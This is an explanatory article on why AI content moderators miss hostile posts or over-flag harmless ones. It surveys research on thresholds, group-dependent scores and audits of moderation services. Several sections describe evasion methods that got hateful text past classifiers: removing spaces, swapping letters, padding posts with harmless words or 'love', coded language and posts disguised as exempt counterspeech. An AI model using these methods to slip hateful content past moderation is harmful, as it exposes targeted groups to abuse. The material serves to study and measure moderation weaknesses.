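# Hostile content disguised in words, symbols and causes that AI moderators favour

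## How AI moderators decide, and what a value-induced blind spot is

Content moderation is checking what people post online against a platform's rules and acting on the posts that break them. On large platforms, software does most of the initial checking. An AI moderator is a model that decides whether a post breaks the rules, either alone or before a person reviews it. One of its standard tasks is to find hate speech, which broadly means attacks on people for their race, religion, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. The people a hateful statement is about are its target group.

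An AI moderator can err by judging harmful content acceptable, which is a miss, or by judging acceptable content harmful, which is over-flagging. Either error may depend on a cue, meaning a word, symbol or framing that can change the verdict without changing the harm in the post, such as an affectionate phrase or the vocabulary of a political cause. If a moderator is more lenient towards posts containing a particular cue, hostile users can borrow it. A value-induced blind spot occurs when the borrowed cue works because the moderator's values favour it. "Values" here means a tendency in the model's verdicts, produced by training or instructions, to treat some tones, groups or causes as benign, with no assumption about what the model feels or believes.

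### From score to verdict

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two systems. One model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech. A separate system uses the prediction to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, send it to human reviewers or take no action. The prediction is usually a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this step for Meta's own products. The model receives an instruction, the written policy and the post, and outputs a probability of violation. Any post at or above the threshold counts as a violation. Engineers choose the threshold using posts whose correct labels they already know, balancing wrong removals against missed violations.

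Suppose a platform removes posts that score 0.9 or more, sends those between 0.6 and 0.9 to human reviewers, and leaves the rest up. A hateful post that scores 0.7 goes to a reviewer. If a cue lowers the score to 0.5, the post stays up, and nobody reviews it unless a user reports it. The cue only has to bring the score below 0.6, even if the AI moderator still doesn't rate the post as harmless.

Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because reviewers see only the posts that scores rank highly. Meta (2024) ranks the posts awaiting review by severity, by how fast they are spreading and by how likely they are to violate the rules. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a simpler version, in which a hatefulness score ranks all tweets in a language and moderators read from the top. The share of tweets reviewed is the number moderators can read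 in a day divided by the number posted that day. Any cue that lowers a post's score moves it down the queue. On average across languages, 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets were profane or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. Reviewers therefore spend time on rude but permissible posts, while politely worded hate probably ranks too low to be reviewed.

Thresholds differ between products, and vendors seldom explain them. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, inferred from verdicts that OpenAI's moderation service flags posts that score about 0.40 or higher, while Mistral's flags them from about 0.63. A moderator that applies the same threshold to everybody can still treat people unequally if its scores are biased, so that the same insult scores lower when its target changes.

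The threshold matters less for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Liu and colleagues found that these models' scores bunch near 0 and 1, because the reasoning usually contains the conclusion before the model gives its label. (Their remedy is to sample several lines of reasoning and average the results.) A cue would then act mostly by changing the conclusion the reasoning reaches, and engineers could do little to correct for it by moving the threshold.

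### Three kinds of moderator

The trained classifier is the oldest of the three designs still in wide use. People label thousands of posts as acceptable or not, and the model learns to reproduce the labels. As OpenAI points out in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier is never given the policy itself and has to infer the rules from similarities among the posts labelled unsafe. It is fast and cheap to run, but changing the rules requires new labels and retraining. It also learns whatever pattern most easily predicts the labels. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the now-deprecated toxicity filter Perspective API, warned of this in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019).

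Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, trained classifiers on one collection of posts and tested them on others with different definitions of hate speech. Performance fell by up to 54 points on a 100-point scale. Part of that drop comes from differences in language and sampling, so the definitions don't account for all of it.

A guard model is a language model trained to label content as safe or unsafe. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes several. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a safe or unsafe flag with one of 14 hazard categories. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy along with the text and returns the probability that the text violates it. Chance and Chang set the threshold for a violation at 0.5. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, gives yes-or-no answers without a category, so an outsider cannot trace a verdict to a rule.

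OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accepts any policy a developer supplies and writes out its reasoning. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, and that it is too slow to run on everything. For some subjects, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select what the slower model reviews, so a post they miss never reaches the better model.

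The third design uses a general language model, the kind that powers chatbots, and puts the platform's rules into its instructions. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) gave the practice its usual name. Policy staff can revise moderation by editing the instructions. Previously, they had to give guidelines to engineers, who gathered labels and trained a model. Meta and other companies are moving toward language models for this work, according to *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

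Putting a rule in a prompt does not ensure that a model will follow it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) describes the platform's rules as one more instruction in a hierarchy that may conflict with them. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tried to measure models' resistance to such rules. They had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, sort 500 posts from a hate speech collection into "remove" and "allow" without any policy, then supplied a stricter or a laxer one. Under the stricter policy, Llama changed its verdict on 48% of the posts it had first allowed, and Mistral on 58%. When the models kept their original verdict, they usually gave it a high probability.

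But these figures exaggerate the problem, because the sets of supposedly contested posts add up to all 500 and so must include harmless posts that even a strict policy would allow. Paschalides and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison that includes newer models. In their tests, written rules changed verdicts but did not reliably bring them closer to the rules. Adding a dataset's own definition changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts. It significantly improved agreement with the human labels in 29% of the comparisons and significantly worsened it in just as many.

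### Measuring a blind spot

The size of a blind spot is a difference between two miss rates:

blind spot = miss rate on harmful posts with the cue − miss rate on matched harmful posts without it

Suppose a tester collects 500 plainly worded hateful posts and 500 matched posts that carry the cue. The moderator misses 80 of the plain posts (16%) and 200 of the posts with the cue (40%). The blind spot is the difference, 24 percentage points. With samples of this size, chance could move the result about five points either way. With 50 posts in each set, the margin would be about 17 points, and the true gap might be anything from 7 to 41 points.

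The posts in that definition must be matched because a higher miss rate doesn't prove there is a blind spot if the posts with the cue are milder. The cleanest solution is a counterfactual test, in which the moderator judges two versions of the same post that differ only in the cue. Someone still has to check that both versions are equally harmful, because a word that changes the verdict sometimes changes the meaning too.

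Borkan and colleagues call the same quantity the "equality gap", but count catches instead of misses (84% against 60% in the example). They object that it describes only one threshold, and a different one might shrink or widen the gap. Where scores are available, they suggest comparing them directly, by measuring how often a random harmful post without the cue scores higher than a random harmful post with it. If this happens half the time, there is no average difference. If it happens well over half the time, the cue is lowering scores.

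A tester who looks only at harmful posts still cannot tell what has gone wrong. The missing evidence is in harmless posts with the same cue. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates a judge's sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart, from its criterion, the readiness to give one answer over the other. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applies the distinction to language models, though to the question of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (read "d-prime"):

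d′ = z(share of harmful posts flagged) − z(share of harmless posts flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. To continue the invented example, let the moderator flag 50 of 500 harmless plain posts. Two different moderators could show the same 24-point blind spot:

| Posts | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 80 of 500 (16%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 2.3 |
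| With the cue, moderator A | 200 of 500 (40%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 2.3 |
| With the cue, moderator B | 200 of 500 (40%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 1.5 |

Moderator A flags fewer posts with the cue, both harmful and harmless, but its sensitivity is intact. It has in effect raised its threshold for those posts, and lowering it would undo most of the damage. Moderator B has become worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones when the cue is present. Lowering its threshold until misses fell back to 16% would mean flagging about 29% of the harmless posts with the cue. A drop in flags on harmless posts suggests a shifted threshold but does not prove one. If the second row had shown 25 flags instead of 10, d′ would be about 1.9, and the moderator would have both a higher threshold and lower sensitivity.

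If the cue is a phrase that a minority uses about itself, moderator A is treating the group's ordinary speech leniently, and correcting that leniency will cause the moderator to wrongly remove some of the group's harmless posts.

### Four causes of a gap

The formula measures a gap but doesn't identify its cause. The cases that follow are sorted by four causes: the moderator's value leanings, word statistics, missing knowledge and written exemptions. Only a gap caused by value leanings is value-induced in the strict sense.

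A model's value leanings may come from the text it first learned from, from safety tuning (later training that teaches a model to refuse or flag harmful content) or from a viewpoint in the prompt. The prompt is the easiest to study because changing it leaves the underlying model the same. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave models political personas and found that their readiness to flag posts changed, while their overall accuracy barely did. Each model had the same learned vocabulary and facts under every persona, so the assigned viewpoint probably caused the difference. This is evidence that a leaning can shift verdicts, but it does not establish which way a model leans without an assigned persona.

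A classifier can show the same pattern without having anything like a preference. If hateful posts in its training data rarely contained a certain friendly word, it will treat that word as evidence that a post is harmless. Language models also depend heavily on surface wording. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave models one criterion at a time. When asked to find offensive wording in a set of news-site comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the comments that contained it, but when asked to find harmful intent, it caught 33%. On a different set, from OpenAI, it caught 90% of the harmful intent, so the weakness depends a good deal on the material. The labels are also uncertain, because they came from another model's scores. Expressing the same sentiment in unusual words is one way to distinguish word statistics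 from values. The pattern should fade if it came from an association with particular words, and persist if it came from a leaning toward the sentiment.

An AI moderator can miss hostile content because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it. For example, it may not know a piece of coded language, meaning innocent-looking words, numbers or emojis that have a hostile meaning for insiders. The Oversight Board lists coded language, sarcasm and humour among the things language models still handle poorly. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge. In Laubrock's experiments, simple classifiers could read the correct answer about authorship from a model's internal activity, even though the model failed to use it in its own answers. A tester can check by explaining the code in the prompt and asking again. If the verdict stays the same, lack of knowledge was probably not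 the cause.

Written exemptions are a different kind of cause, because the moderator may be following its rules exactly. Platforms often protect satire, news reporting and counterspeech, which answers or condemns hate and often quotes it. They may also protect reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use in pride or fellowship. The definitions that Paschalides and colleagues collected differ on these exemptions: one exempts reporting and the rejection of hate, another exempts counterspeech and reclaimed slurs, and a third omits the author's stance.

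One of them also excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. A moderator that follows this definition will allow every such attack, and a tester who counts them as hate will record a large blind spot. The rule's author chose that exclusion, so retraining the model would be the wrong fix. A different problem arises when a hostile user disguises a post as an exempt one. The moderator then has to judge whether the news report or condemnation is genuine, often from a few words and without knowing who wrote them.

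## The word "love" and the early toxicity filters

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service for websites. A site sent it a comment and received a score for toxicity, which Jigsaw defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. Publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media adopted it, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Perspective and the research models of the same period are the simplest examples of a cue lowering a score, because word counts explain most of their errors.

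### Seven models and three kinds of change

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt seven hate speech models from four earlier papers. Two worked on short sequences of characters and five on whole words. Some were logistic regressions, which give each feature a weight and add the weights up. Others were neural networks, including two designs (LSTM and CNN+GRU) that process words in order. Each model did much better on posts from the dataset it was trained on than on posts from the other datasets.

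The team then altered the hateful test posts in three ways that left the message readable:

- They changed the spelling, by swapping letters or replacing letters with digits.
- They changed the spacing, by splitting words or by removing every space.
- They added 10 to 50 unrelated words at the end, taken either from a list of common English words or from the harmless posts in the model's own training data.

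The table gives F1 scores for hateful posts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most hateful posts and wrongly flags few harmless ones. Because the harmless posts stayed the same, a fall in F1 means the model missed more hateful posts.

| Model and training data | Unaltered | Swapped letters | No spaces | Added words from harmless posts | Added words, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
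| Characters, logistic regression (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Characters, neural network (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Words, LSTM (racist and sexist tweets) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Words, CNN+GRU (racist and sexist tweets) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Words, CNN+GRU (tweets on refugees and Muslims) | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
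| Words, CNN+GRU (hateful tweets against all others) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Words, logistic regression (hateful, offensive and other tweets) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Removing the spaces disabled every word model, because the whole post became one long word that was not in its training data. The character models kept most of their evidence, because the letters of an insult stayed in the same order. They lost only the sequences that included a space.

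The character models lost their advantage when the researchers added words, which hurt character and word models to a comparable degree. Common English words brought the two character models down to 0.48 and 0.50, almost exactly as far as words from harmless posts did. The choice of words mattered more for the LSTM, which fell to 0.27 with common words and 0.15 with words from harmless posts. Most of the damage therefore came from diluting the hateful text, and some came from particular words that the model had learned to associate with harmless posts. Both effects are a matter of word statistics and don't require a leaning toward kindness.

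The added words barely affected one model. Gröndahl and colleagues attributed this to its training data, in which most of the non-hateful tweets were offensive, so ordinary words were poor evidence that a post was non-hateful.

### The fall from 0.99 to 0.15

For their last test, the researchers removed all the spaces and added the word "love". F1 scores, averaged here over hateful and other posts, fell to 0.01 or less for the five word models and from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55 for the character models. The team also made both changes to nine insulting sentences and tested them on Perspective. Their toxicity scores fell from between 0.88 and 0.99 to below 0.40, the level under which Perspective described a comment as unlikely to be considered toxic.

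The largest drop, from 0.99 to 0.15, came from both changes together. The study gives no Perspective score for adding "love" alone, so the drop can't be attributed to that word by itself. The result was also an outlier, since the other eight sentences ended between 0.35 and 0.37. The sentences were mostly insults to voters and people with opposing opinions, so they show little about how Perspective treated attacks on protected groups.

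### A filter that adds up words

An invented filter shows how the two changes work together. It counts insults and kind words, adds up their weights and converts the sum z into a score:

z = −1 + 4 × (insults) − 3 × (kind words)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The −1 is the filter's bias, its starting point before it has counted anything. A word outside its vocabulary has a weight of zero.

| Post | Sum (z) | Score |
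|---|---|---|
| One insult | −1 + 4 = 3 | 0.95 |
| One insult and one kind word | −1 + 4 − 3 = 0 | 0.50 |
| One insult, unrecognisable without its spaces | −1 | 0.27 |
| The unrecognisable insult and one kind word | −1 − 3 = −4 | 0.02 |

A weight of −3 divides the odds that a post is toxic by e³, or about 20. The kind word in the second row therefore lowers the odds from 20 to 1 to even. The platform imagined in the previous section removes posts at 0.9 and sends those above 0.6 to reviewers, so it would remove the first post automatically and leave the second up without review.

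The sum doesn't reflect who is loved and who is hated. A post that expresses love for one group and contempt for another gets the same score if the two groups are swapped, because it contains the same words. Models that use short phrases or process words in order can pick up some of this difference, but Gröndahl and colleagues found that the more elaborate models performed no better than the simple ones on unaltered posts. They suspected that all the models had learned little more than which words and short phrases occur in hateful posts.

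"All You Need is 'Love'" describes the mistake as judging hate by its "prevalence" instead of its "presence". One hateful sentence makes a post hateful, however much harmless text surrounds it, but a classifier judges by which class the whole post resembles more. Spammers had already exploited the same weakness in email filters by padding their messages with words typical of legitimate mail.

### What retraining and character models could fix

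Gröndahl and colleagues retrained each model on its original data plus an altered copy of every post. This taught the models that hateful posts can also contain irrelevant words, and the LSTM recovered almost completely, from 0.15 to 0.69. Aalto University's *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019) maintains that the weakness is "built into the very nature of probabilistic classification" and that more complex models will not remove it. The LSTM's recovery suggests that this claim is too strong, since a classifier can learn to give irrelevant words little weight if it is trained on suitable examples. But the retrained models were tested on new posts padded in the same way as their training data, which is easier than facing a user who tries something different.

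Retraining failed completely for word models when the spaces were missing, because each run-together post is a new "word" and training on one doesn't help with the next. Retraining also did little for the two models trained on tweets in which hate was rare. The word-based logistic regression got worse, from 0.45 to 0.30, probably because most of the padded examples were non-hateful and strengthened the association between the extra words and harmless posts.

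Jigsaw eventually moved Perspective to a character-level design. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads text as raw bytes and learns how to group them. They chose this design partly because a fixed vocabulary is vulnerable to misspellings, emojis and disguised words. It protects against changes in spelling and spacing, but the 2018 results give no reason to expect it to resist added words. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), small automated changes to hateful text still got past Perspective in 79% to 92% of attempts.

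### Harmless posts that name a minority

The same arithmetic also makes filters flag harmless text. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a toxicity classifier trained at Jigsaw on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences, such as a man saying that he is gay. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Roughly one comment in ten was toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The classifier had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity, which would be a positive weight in the invented filter.

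To correct this, the team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that used the overrepresented group names. They matched the passages to the lengths of the existing comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. They then tested the result on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, in which only the group name varied. Differences between group names in how often harmless sentences were wrongly flagged shrank by 29%, while adding the same number of random passages did not shrink them. Differences in how often toxic sentences were missed also narrowed, and overall performance was almost unchanged. The correction took little effort, but it left most of the disparity in place and worked only for names on the team's list.

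### HateCheck

These failures had been easy to overlook because developers usually judged a model by one overall score on posts resembling its training data. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) replaced that score with 29 tests, chosen from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as counterspeech and reclaimed slurs. Five people labelled each sentence, and the researchers dropped the disputed ones, leaving 3,728. They credit Gröndahl and colleagues for two tests of altered spacing, and Dixon and colleagues for the tests of harmless sentences that name a group.

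When tested in December 2020, Perspective caught 90% of the hateful sentences but passed only 48% of the harmless ones. It caught 80% of hateful sentences with missing spaces, compared with 99% of plain statements of hatred. SiftNinja, a commercial rival, passed 87% of the harmless sentences but caught only 9% of the hateful ones.

Perspective wrongly flagged 46% of positive statements about protected groups, including plain declarations of love for them. One research model, built on Google's language model BERT, flagged 78%. The kind words often failed to offset the group name and whatever else had raised the score, so they did not reliably get a sentence past even this generation of filters.

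Many HateCheck sentences differ only in the group they name, so the suite also works as a counterfactual test. Recent audits apply this method to far more target groups. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) ran such tests on a chatbot. The original suite has no test that adds kind words to a hateful post, so a model could pass all 29 tests and still have the weakness that Gröndahl and colleagues found. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

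### After Perspective

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It offers customers no help in moving elsewhere. Many customers are turning to the guard models and general language models described in the previous section. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, replies to worried users recommend Discourse's language-model tools.

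The closure also limits what can be learned from the old results. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly without giving users fixed versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A score from 2018 therefore describes the service as it was that year, and from January nobody will be able to check even the final version. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will at least preserve a fixed comparison.

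Some of Perspective's errors may outlast it. Google and DeepMind have reported using it to remove toxic text from their language models' training data. Perspective over-flagged African-American English, reclaimed slurs and posts about LGBT people, so this filtering would have removed a disproportionate amount of these groups' ordinary speech. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the resulting models understand such speech less well. Newer models still over-flag. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that GPT-4o wrongly flagged harmless comments, including some without offensive words.

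Some evidence suggests that dilution still matters. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) mixed harmless words into toxic text and examined its embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents meaning. The more harmless words the text contained, the closer its embedding was to those of harmless text. This makes a moderation model more likely to miss the toxicity, although the embedding alone doesn't determine whether the text is flagged.

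Kindness seems to matter much less. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rated 8,000 texts for toxicity with and without an added emotional passage. Joyful or encouraging passages written by a language model lowered the average rating by about 1.3%. Angry ones lowered it more, by 1.9%, so a friendly tone cannot explain the effect. Passages written by people changed the average by less than 0.15%, whatever their mood. These shifts are tiny compared with those from 2018, but ratings of individual posts could have changed more than the average.

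## Seven moderation systems judging the same insults to 125 groups

Friendly passages barely moved GPT-4o mini's average rating, but changing the target of an insult can double the score a moderation system gives it. Fasching and Lelkes showed this effect of the target by running 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven moderation systems. The sentences applied the same insults, compliments and neutral remarks to each of 125 groups.

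### The test sentences

Each hostile sentence named a group, preceded by "all" or "some", and made one of 54 hostile claims about it. (The paper gives the number as 55, but only 54 fits its totals.) The claims ranged from oversensitivity to being less than human. Most sentences also had one of 70 endings, from vague calls for action to calls for extermination. Counting "no ending" as a 71st option, the combinations come to:

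2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500 sentences, or 7,668 for each group

The targets included racial and religious groups, as well as Ivy League students, environmental activists and Nazis. Some of the 125 names were slurs, so one community could appear under several names.

Two of the seven systems were dedicated moderation services, from OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Four were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The seventh was Perspective. The general models date from 2024 and are now outdated, but OpenAI was still offering its September 2024 moderation model this June, according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

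The general models gave each sentence a yes-or-no verdict and a rating, without a definition of hate speech to work from. Fasching and Lelkes also tested ten prompts on 1,000 sentences. The prompts differed in length, detail and definitions, but each model's answers barely changed, so the prompt probably doesn't explain why the models disagreed with one another.

### Where the systems agreed

On a scale from 0 to 1, hostile sentences averaged 0.94 on Mistral's moderation service and 0.51 on Perspective. The systems came closest to agreeing about sexual orientation, gender and race:

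| Type of group | Average score | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Gender | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Race | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Religion | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Ideology | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Economic class | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Education | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Personal interests | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Fasching and Lelkes take this to mean that moderators recognise attacks on traditionally protected groups more readily. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation in the names they used for the groups. Slurs make up five of the eight names for sexual orientation, six of the nine for gender and apparently 15 of the 20 for race, while the names for education and interests are mostly plain descriptions. A slur raises the score on almost any system, and scores near the top of the scale can't differ much.

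The scores for the plain names support this. Average scores for insults to Asians ranged from 0.63 to nearly 1 across the systems, about the same spread as for Christians (0.59 to 0.97). The spread for "woke people" was wider, from 0.42 to 0.94.

OpenAI's service had the largest gap between its scores for insults to Christians and to woke people. It gave insults to Christians an average of 0.81 and the same insults to woke people 0.42. Among the other systems with published scores for both groups, the difference was at most 0.12.

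The study measures how differently the systems score the same insults when the target changes. It doesn't measure miss rates, because it doesn't specify which sentences a platform should remove. Few platforms would want to protect Nazis from insult as carefully as they protect Asians, and the study doesn't establish how much of the unequal treatment is a mistake.

### A separate boundary for each group

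A model can also give two groups' insults the same rating and still flag only one of them. To look for this, Fasching and Lelkes used logistic regression to relate each general model's verdicts to its ratings, one group at a time:

chance of a "hate speech" verdict = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − b)))

Here s is the rating, k is how sharply the verdicts change as the rating rises, and b is the decision boundary, the rating at which the model is as likely to flag a sentence as to pass it. Suppose k is 20 and insults to two groups all receive a rating of 0.5. If the boundary is 0.4 for one group and 0.6 for the other, the model flags 88% of the insults to the first group and 12% of those to the second.

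Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tended to have the lowest boundaries. For two of the slurs, their boundaries were effectively zero, so the models flagged almost any hostile sentence containing either slur. DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large mostly had boundaries between 0.4 and 0.6. Mistral Large's was about 0.4 for Christians and woke people, 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs.

That last result isn't enough to conclude that Mistral Large protects Christians better than the targets of anti-Black slurs. A high boundary causes few misses if the ratings are higher still, so neither the boundary nor the ratings mean much alone. Mistral Large also refused to rate many sentences containing slurs, which makes its boundary for them uncertain. Because the models gave their verdict before their rating, the boundary describes how the two answers relate and isn't necessarily a rule the models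 applied.

The two dedicated services have no such group boundaries, because each uses a single threshold for everyone.

### Misses and over-flagging in commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured errors directly by testing five commercial services in 2024 on posts that people had already labelled. The table compares a collection of short, explicit posts with one that focuses on implied hate, such as stereotypes.

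| Service | Explicit: hateful posts missed | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Implied: hateful posts missed | Implied: harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20% | 44% | 25% | 13% |
| Google | 4% | 77% | 22% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 61% | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 41% | 53% | 9% |
| Perspective | 21% | 42% | 55% | 22% |

Most services flagged far too many posts when the posts were explicit and missed far more hate when it was implied. Hartmann and colleagues trace both errors largely to group names, based on how the services' scores changed when words were hidden. Words such as "gay" and "Jews" pushed many harmless posts over the threshold. Implied hate often omits the group's name, which was the evidence the services relied on most.

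The team also swapped the names of minority groups for those of majority groups in otherwise identical sentences. The minority version usually scored higher, especially with "gay", which raised scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". But sentences naming Latino groups usually scored lower than those with "white". Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too few attacks on Latino and Asian people, which would also explain why the services missed more of these attacks.

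In one collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jews, although half of the 400 were harmless. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, divided the rate of wrong flags on each group's harmless text by the overall rate, so a score of 2 would mean twice the usual rate. Seven of the nine groups generally scored above 1, including men and white people, so the problem is not confined to minorities. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The reasons for the flags also followed stereotypes. The services tended to flag text about disability for self-harm and text about non-Christian religions for hate and violence.

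### The reasons models give

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran a counterfactual test with 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, 325 of them hateful. Each template has seven versions, one for each target group. In September 2026 they gave the sentences to four current models from Chinese developers and asked for a verdict and a short reason. All four models scored at least 95% on the full suite.

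For each group, they calculated:

excess miss rate = miss rate for the group − average miss rate for the other six groups on the same templates

Some systems missed attacks on women more often than attacks on other groups. Hy4 Preview missed 32 of the 325 attacks on women, or about 10%, compared with an average of between 1% and 2% for the other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash showed no clear gap.

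The models gave different reasons, as well as different verdicts, when only the target of an insult changed. In 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed only or mainly for women, it described the attack on women as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but described an identical attack on another group as hatred of a protected group. DeepSeek did the same in 9 of 16 templates. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, so Wang and Song treat the reasons only as each model's stated standard.

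English usage may explain some of this. "Woman" is the ordinary word for an adult female, so a threat against "that woman" may have nothing to do with her sex. A threat that mentions someone's religion or transgender status is more likely to be about that trait. HateCheck counts both kinds of threat as hateful, though the first arguably isn't. This ambiguity doesn't explain why Hy4 also missed some hateful statements about women as a group.

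The researchers added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt to see whether the models just needed clearer rules. The definition lists sex, national origin and ethnic origin as protected traits, but not immigration status.

| Model and target | Excess miss rate without the definition | Excess miss rate with the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 points | 6.7 points |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
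| GLM, women | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 points | 6.7 points |

The reductions for women were small enough to be chance, although a real improvement of two or three points is also possible. The definition worsened the results for immigrants. Hy4 passed 13 attacks it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. Leaving a group out of the definition therefore had a clearer effect on the verdicts than naming one.

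When the sentences were identical, most differences between groups in the models' over-flagging disappeared. Much of the apparent bias came from reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups.

### Rozado's audit of OpenAI

The idea that such gaps reflect political values goes back at least to *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Rozado tested OpenAI's moderation service in January 2023, combining 356 negative adjectives with 19 templates to produce 6,764 sentences about each group. The service gave the same insults higher hate scores when they were aimed at women rather than men, liberals rather than conservatives, and Democrats rather than Republicans. In a ranking of 78 group names, disabled, Black and gay people were at the top, and Republicans and wealthy people were at the bottom.

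Whether an insult targeted men or women explained about 8% of the variation in scores, and party labels explained about 2%.

In Rozado's reading, the service was often, but not always, stricter about insults to groups that left-leaning people regard as vulnerable. The brief lists exceptions: the service gave little protection to old, poor or less educated people, and it favoured Democrats over Republicans, although neither party's supporters are usually considered disadvantaged.

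The full ranking contains stronger evidence against a consistent political leaning. "Blacks" came 2nd and "African Americans" 19th. "Asians" came 5th, but Chinese people came 34th and Japanese people 36th. People without a disability ranked 24th, just above Native Americans at 26th. No familiar view of who is vulnerable would produce that order. A model that had learned to associate the word "disability" with abuse could easily rank people without a disability that high, because the association could hold even after the word "without".

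### Written rules, training data and harm

OpenAI's rules explain much of the lower end of the ranking. Rozado looked only at the hate category, which OpenAI now defines as hate based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability or caste. It counts abuse of any other group, such as chess players, as harassment. Wealth, education, age and politics are not on the list. When OpenAI published the design of the service in 2022, the harassment category was not yet available to customers, so insults to Republicans had no obvious category. The current list may not match the rules of early 2023 exactly, but it fits the results for both rich and poor people, which left-wing sympathies don't explain.

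The rules cover both women and men, and they don't cover political affiliation, so they can't explain why women scored above men or why Democrats and Republicans scored differently.

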